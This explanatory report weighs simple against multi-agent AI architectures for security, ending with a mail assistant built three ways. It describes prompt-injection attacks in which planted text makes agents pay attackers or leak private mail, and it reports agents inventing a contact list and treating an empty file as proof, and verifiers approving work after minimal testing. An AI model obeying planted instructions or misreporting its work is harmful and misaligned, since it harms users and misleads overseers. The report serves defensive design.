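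Garby and colleagues respond to the flaws in CaMeL by building an interpreter with computer-checked proofs of its security. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent running on this interpreter resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, so stronger enforcement need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

A correct interpreter can still enforce an inadequate policy. In a banking example from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a list of approved accounts stops a planted instruction to pay the attacker, but not an instruction to pay an approved company a second time.

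## The case for simple architectures and the conditions for adding complexity

The evidence for simplicity most strongly supports removing tools and privileges. Its support for using only one agent is weaker, because a single agent that reads strangers' email and has access to every tool is a simple design but can do a lot of damage if hijacked. Adding an agent can make a system safer if the agents only need to exchange a few fixed fields and ordinary code blocks everything else.

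### The argument and its origin

The argument for simplicity has three steps:

1. Each tool, agent or link adds places where hostile text or an error can enter.
2. A system with fewer components is easier to secure and inspect.
3. Builders should therefore use the fewest components that can do the task.

The best-known argument for simple architectures comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The first of its eight design principles is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping a design as small and simple as possible. Normal use reveals mistakes that break ordinary functions, but not mistakes that open an unwanted way into the system, because ordinary users never try that way in. Finding these mistakes requires reading the software line by line, which is practical only if the design is small.

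Teachers still use the list. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces it for a university course on computer security. The rule was already familiar when Saltzer (1973) called it tiresome to hear in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, a draft about an early shared computer system.

The reasoning applies well to agents. An assistant with an unneeded file-sharing tool may work normally for months before a planted instruction makes it share a file. The remedy, line-by-line inspection, is harder to apply because nobody can check a language model that way. An auditor can read only the surrounding code, such as the permission checks and the rules for handoffs. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* restates the principle in terms of testing, since a simpler design is easier to test and validate. Testing works on models, but it covers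 only the attacks someone thought to try.

Saltzer and Schroeder stressed simplicity mainly for protection mechanisms, the parts of a system that decide who may do what. Their argument therefore supports a short, readable permission check more directly than it supports using a single agent.

The third step also depends on what a builder counts. A system with one agent and twelve tools has fewer agents than a system with three agents and four tools each, but the same number of tools. If only one of the three agents reads outside text, and code restricts what it can pass on, planted text can directly reach four tools instead of twelve.

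### What governments advise

In May 2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies write that every component of an agent system widens its attack surface. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also advise organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

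Yet some of their recommendations add components. They advise developers to separate agents by function, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and to strictly control handoffs between them. They also suggest a second agent to check new tasks against policy. The guidance does not explain how to weigh the benefits of these additions against the attack surface they create, and it relies on invented scenarios rather than measurements.

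Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The report distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations run agents under shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The less control an organisation has over the other agents, the more it depends on safeguards it cannot put in place alone.

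Reid and colleagues recommend considering whether a task needs an agent. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the sequence of steps and calls a language model only for some of them. The lamp shop could have a model extract the order number from an email, have code look up the order, and ask an employee to approve the refund. Planted text could still make the model return a false order number but could not make it choose another tool.

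A builder may also end up with more agents than planned. If a customer uses her own agent to write to the lamp shop, the shop's single agent becomes part of a two-agent system that the shop has never tested. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the official summary of the report, advises organisations to assume that an agent open to strangers may come under attack, and to limit what it can reach inside the organisation.

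The report brings together earlier studies and advice from industry, but it does not test its recommended controls in an experiment.

### What developers report

Developers who recommend a single agent usually cite cost and reliability, not security. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens went to duplicated context, messages and summaries, and each handoff could lose information. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

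Anthropic found that several agents consistently did better in three situations:

- Irrelevant material from one part of a task crowds the context needed for another.
- Parts of the task can run in parallel.
- Specialised tools or instructions make an agent more reliable.

An example of the first is a support agent that needs information about a customer's order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history takes more than 2,000 tokens, but a second agent can reduce it to the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

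A large toolset is a weaker reason to add agents. Anthropic considers 15 to 20 tools a sign that an agent may be struggling, but it recommends first loading tool descriptions on demand, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

Yan (2025), whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, argued more firmly for a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He imagined two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One drew a background that looked like Super Mario Bros., the other made a bird that moved incorrectly, and a third had to combine them. Sending both agents the original request may not solve the problem, because each still makes choices the other can't see. Yan therefore recommended sharing the full record of earlier work and defaulting to a single agent that works through the task in order.

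This advice improves consistency, but it conflicts with security, because a planted line in the first mail can then influence every later step.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems worked well. In the successful designs, one agent made all the changes while others offered advice or reviewed the work. A separate reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposed, and about 58% of them were severe. The reviewer worked best when it started without the coding agent's context. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shared the context, so it is unclear how much this helped.

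Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large jobs among other agents, but Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". He notes that the best-known demonstrations of large groups of agents, such as building a web browser, had simple, checkable measures of success that most real software lacks.

If one agent makes all the changes, only that agent needs permission to make them. However, a read-only helper can still pick up a planted instruction and pass it to that agent in its advice.

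### One agent can hold too many privileges

The strongest security objection to a single agent comes from least privilege, another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or attack and shortens audits. If only one component can issue refunds, someone investigating a false refund can start there and trace its instructions backwards.

The Five Eyes guidance illustrates the danger with a purchasing agent that has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

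Supporters of simple designs can reply that the organisation should remove some of the agent's tools or restrict them instead of adding agents. This often works, as with the restricted refund tool described earlier. But some tasks need both outside text and powerful tools. In those cases, using a separate model to read the outside text can stop planted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions.

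Separating agents contains an attack only if the barriers between them work. In another scenario from the guidance, a support agent checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses the agent to reach customer accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of a permission check.

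They also recommended separation of privilege, in which an action requires two keys held by different people or programs. Having a second agent approve a refund may not provide an independent second key, because the same planted text could fool both agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A database check is a better second key, because instructions written in the mail have no effect on it.

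### Some work benefits from several agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the best-known evidence for using several agents. A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own evaluation. In one task, the multi-agent system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

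Willison (2025), a prominent sceptic, wrote in *Anthropic*, a short post about the system, that he had seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one good prompt usually worked. The result left him "sold" on the approach, though he noted its high token use.

The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not publish the scores behind it. It could mean a rise from 20% to 38%, or from 50% to 95%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding agents from that of using more computing. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which is nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

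Anthropic argues that multiple agents with separate contexts can use more tokens than a single agent could. This is plausible for wide searches, but when Kim and colleagues matched the token budgets, teams of agents did at best slightly better than a single agent at web research.

Anthropic also acknowledges limits to the gain. Tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most coding, were a poor fit at the time. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When subagents were given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

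Agents can search in parallel without all having the power to act. If the subagents can only search and read, adding more of them brings in more outside text but no new tools that send mail or move money. A search request can still carry private data out, so agents that browse the open web should not have access to confidential files. Anthropic's evaluation measured research quality, not resistance to attack.

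### Stronger models weaken both sides of the argument

Some newer models resist nearly all planted instructions in standard tests, so an extra tool may add less risk than it did in 2024. A builder might therefore accept a larger toolset instead of restricting the agent or adding a separate reader.

That would be risky for an agent open to strangers. In the public competition described earlier, even the most resistant model sometimes followed a planted instruction, and an attacker can keep trying. Better model judgement also doesn't help when the surrounding software accepts a fake click or sends a call to the wrong tool.

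Stronger models also make some extra agents unnecessary. Anthropic notes that its more capable models can increasingly check subagents' work without a separate verifier, and that better context management lets one agent handle longer jobs. But Yan credits better models with making cooperation between agents practical. A builder who changes the model should therefore test whether each added agent is still worth having.

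### Conditions for adding complexity

An extra agent is easiest to justify when the task divides into largely independent parts. Anthropic gives the example of researching market trends in Asia and in Europe, which two agents can do separately. Planning, writing and testing the same software feature should not be split between agents, because the agent at each stage needs to know why the earlier choices were made.

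Before dividing a task, a builder can write out the message that would have to pass between the parts. If a few fixed fields are enough, the handoff loses little and leaves little room for a planted instruction. If the message needs a page of explanation, one agent should probably do both parts. This is also why splitting reading and acting between two agents can work, even though they are consecutive stages of the same job.

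**Developers should build a team of agents only after a single agent has failed a fair test.** The single agent should have the same model as the proposed team, a comparable token budget, good instructions and only the tools it needs. It can fail by completing too few tasks or by letting too many attacks succeed. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 queries, which is enough to detect a rise in success from 30% to 80%. With so few queries, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

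**Code must enforce the separation between agents.** Even if the reading agent is told not to issue refunds, it can still do so if it has access to the refund tool. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, passing on only the permissions needed for the delegated task, and checking those permissions again before every privileged action. The code also has to stop subagents when it stops their supervisor, because they may otherwise keep running unsupervised.

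**Handoffs need fixed fields and a log.** Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to Sydney. The free-text request leaves out the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with empty fields for both details would have made the agent stop and ask.

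Fixed fields show when information is missing, but they can still hold false values, so the log should also record where each value came from. Tracing is harder when agents react to one another's messages through a shared channel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that one alert can then set off a series of events across five agents. If the router loses a message, the work doesn't happen and no error appears.

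**An agent's output needs checking before other agents build on it.** Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which four agents from several companies organised an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

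Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but checking the file against its supposed source would have exposed it. A checking agent helps only if it has specific criteria. Anthropic found that verifiers may run one or two tests and then approve everything, so it advises builders to require the full set.

**The whole system needs testing under attack**, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and deliberately introducing faults, such as corrupted messages and contradictory tool results. The builder should run the same attacks against the simpler design, since otherwise they can't tell whether the added parts helped. Thorough testing takes many runs, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents and the same starting point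 can lead to different outcomes. If the builder can't do that much testing, they have a good reason not to deploy the complex system.

### One mail assistant built in three ways

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop wants an assistant to arrange meetings with people who write to her. It has to read the request, check her calendar, add the appointment and reply.

The first design is a general office assistant with twelve tools. Three bring in text from strangers by reading mail, opening attachments or fetching web pages. Five can read private data: the same mail and attachment tools, plus the tools that read files, contacts and the calendar. Five can send data out, by sending mail, inviting guests, sharing files, setting a forwarding rule or fetching a web address that contains the data. The last two delete mail and edit the calendar. An attacker therefore has 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 possible paths for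 stealing data.

The second design keeps one agent but gives it only four tools, which read mail, read the calendar, edit the calendar and send mail. It can do the same job with 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 paths for theft.

The third design uses the same four tools but separates reading from acting. Ordinary code fetches each email and gives it to a reading model that has no tools. That model can return only three values: the type of request, a date in the next 60 days and a length of 30 or 60 minutes. An acting model uses these values to choose a time, and code puts the time into a fixed reply. If the code works, text planted in an email cannot give the acting model an instruction.

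The table also uses Iyer and Babu's scores for privileges, with 1 point for a change the user can reverse and 4 for an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. It assumes that deleted mail can be restored and that the calendar contains no hostile text.

| | One agent, twelve tools | One agent, four tools | Separated reader and actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that bring in strangers' text | 3 | 1 | 1 |
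| Paths for stealing data | 75 | 2 | 0 |
| Privilege score of the whole system | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Privilege score of the model that reads the mail | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Audit record | One log with up to twelve kinds of call | One log with up to four kinds of call | Log of tool calls plus the three values from each mail |

Removing eight of the twelve tools eliminates 73 of the 75 paths without adding anything to the system, so it is the obvious first step. Dividing the twelve tools among three agents that exchange free text would not eliminate any paths. An attacker could still use the two paths left in the four-tool agent to steal data, by planting an instruction that makes it copy private mail into its reply. Allowing replies only to the original sender would not help if the sender is the attacker.

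The separated design closes these paths but needs a second model and more code, which may have flaws. For example, if the code copies an email's subject line into the title of an appointment, the acting model may read a planted instruction when it next checks the calendar. The calendar tool should therefore return only free and busy times. A stranger could still supply false values to fill the calendar with fake meetings, or learn when the owner is free, so the code should limit bookings and how many time slots it offers.

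Both changes help an audit. If one of the owner's files leaks, an auditor can quickly rule out the two smaller designs because neither can open her files. If the assistant books the wrong day, the separated design's record shows whether the reading model returned the wrong date or the mistake came later. The four-tool agent could record the same three values before booking anything, but a planted instruction could still influence its later actions.

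The separated design can also do less than the four-tool agent. If someone asks for a meeting and wants to know whether to bring a contract, the four-tool agent could answer, but the three values in the separated design can't represent the question, so the code has to pass the mail to the owner.

The better choice depends partly on how many replies the owner can check. If she gets ten requests a day, she can use the four-tool agent and approve each message and its recipient before it goes out. If she gets hundreds, she will probably start approving replies without reading them, so the separated design is safer. Because the acting model handles only three values, she could replace it with a short program that finds a free time and fills in the reply.
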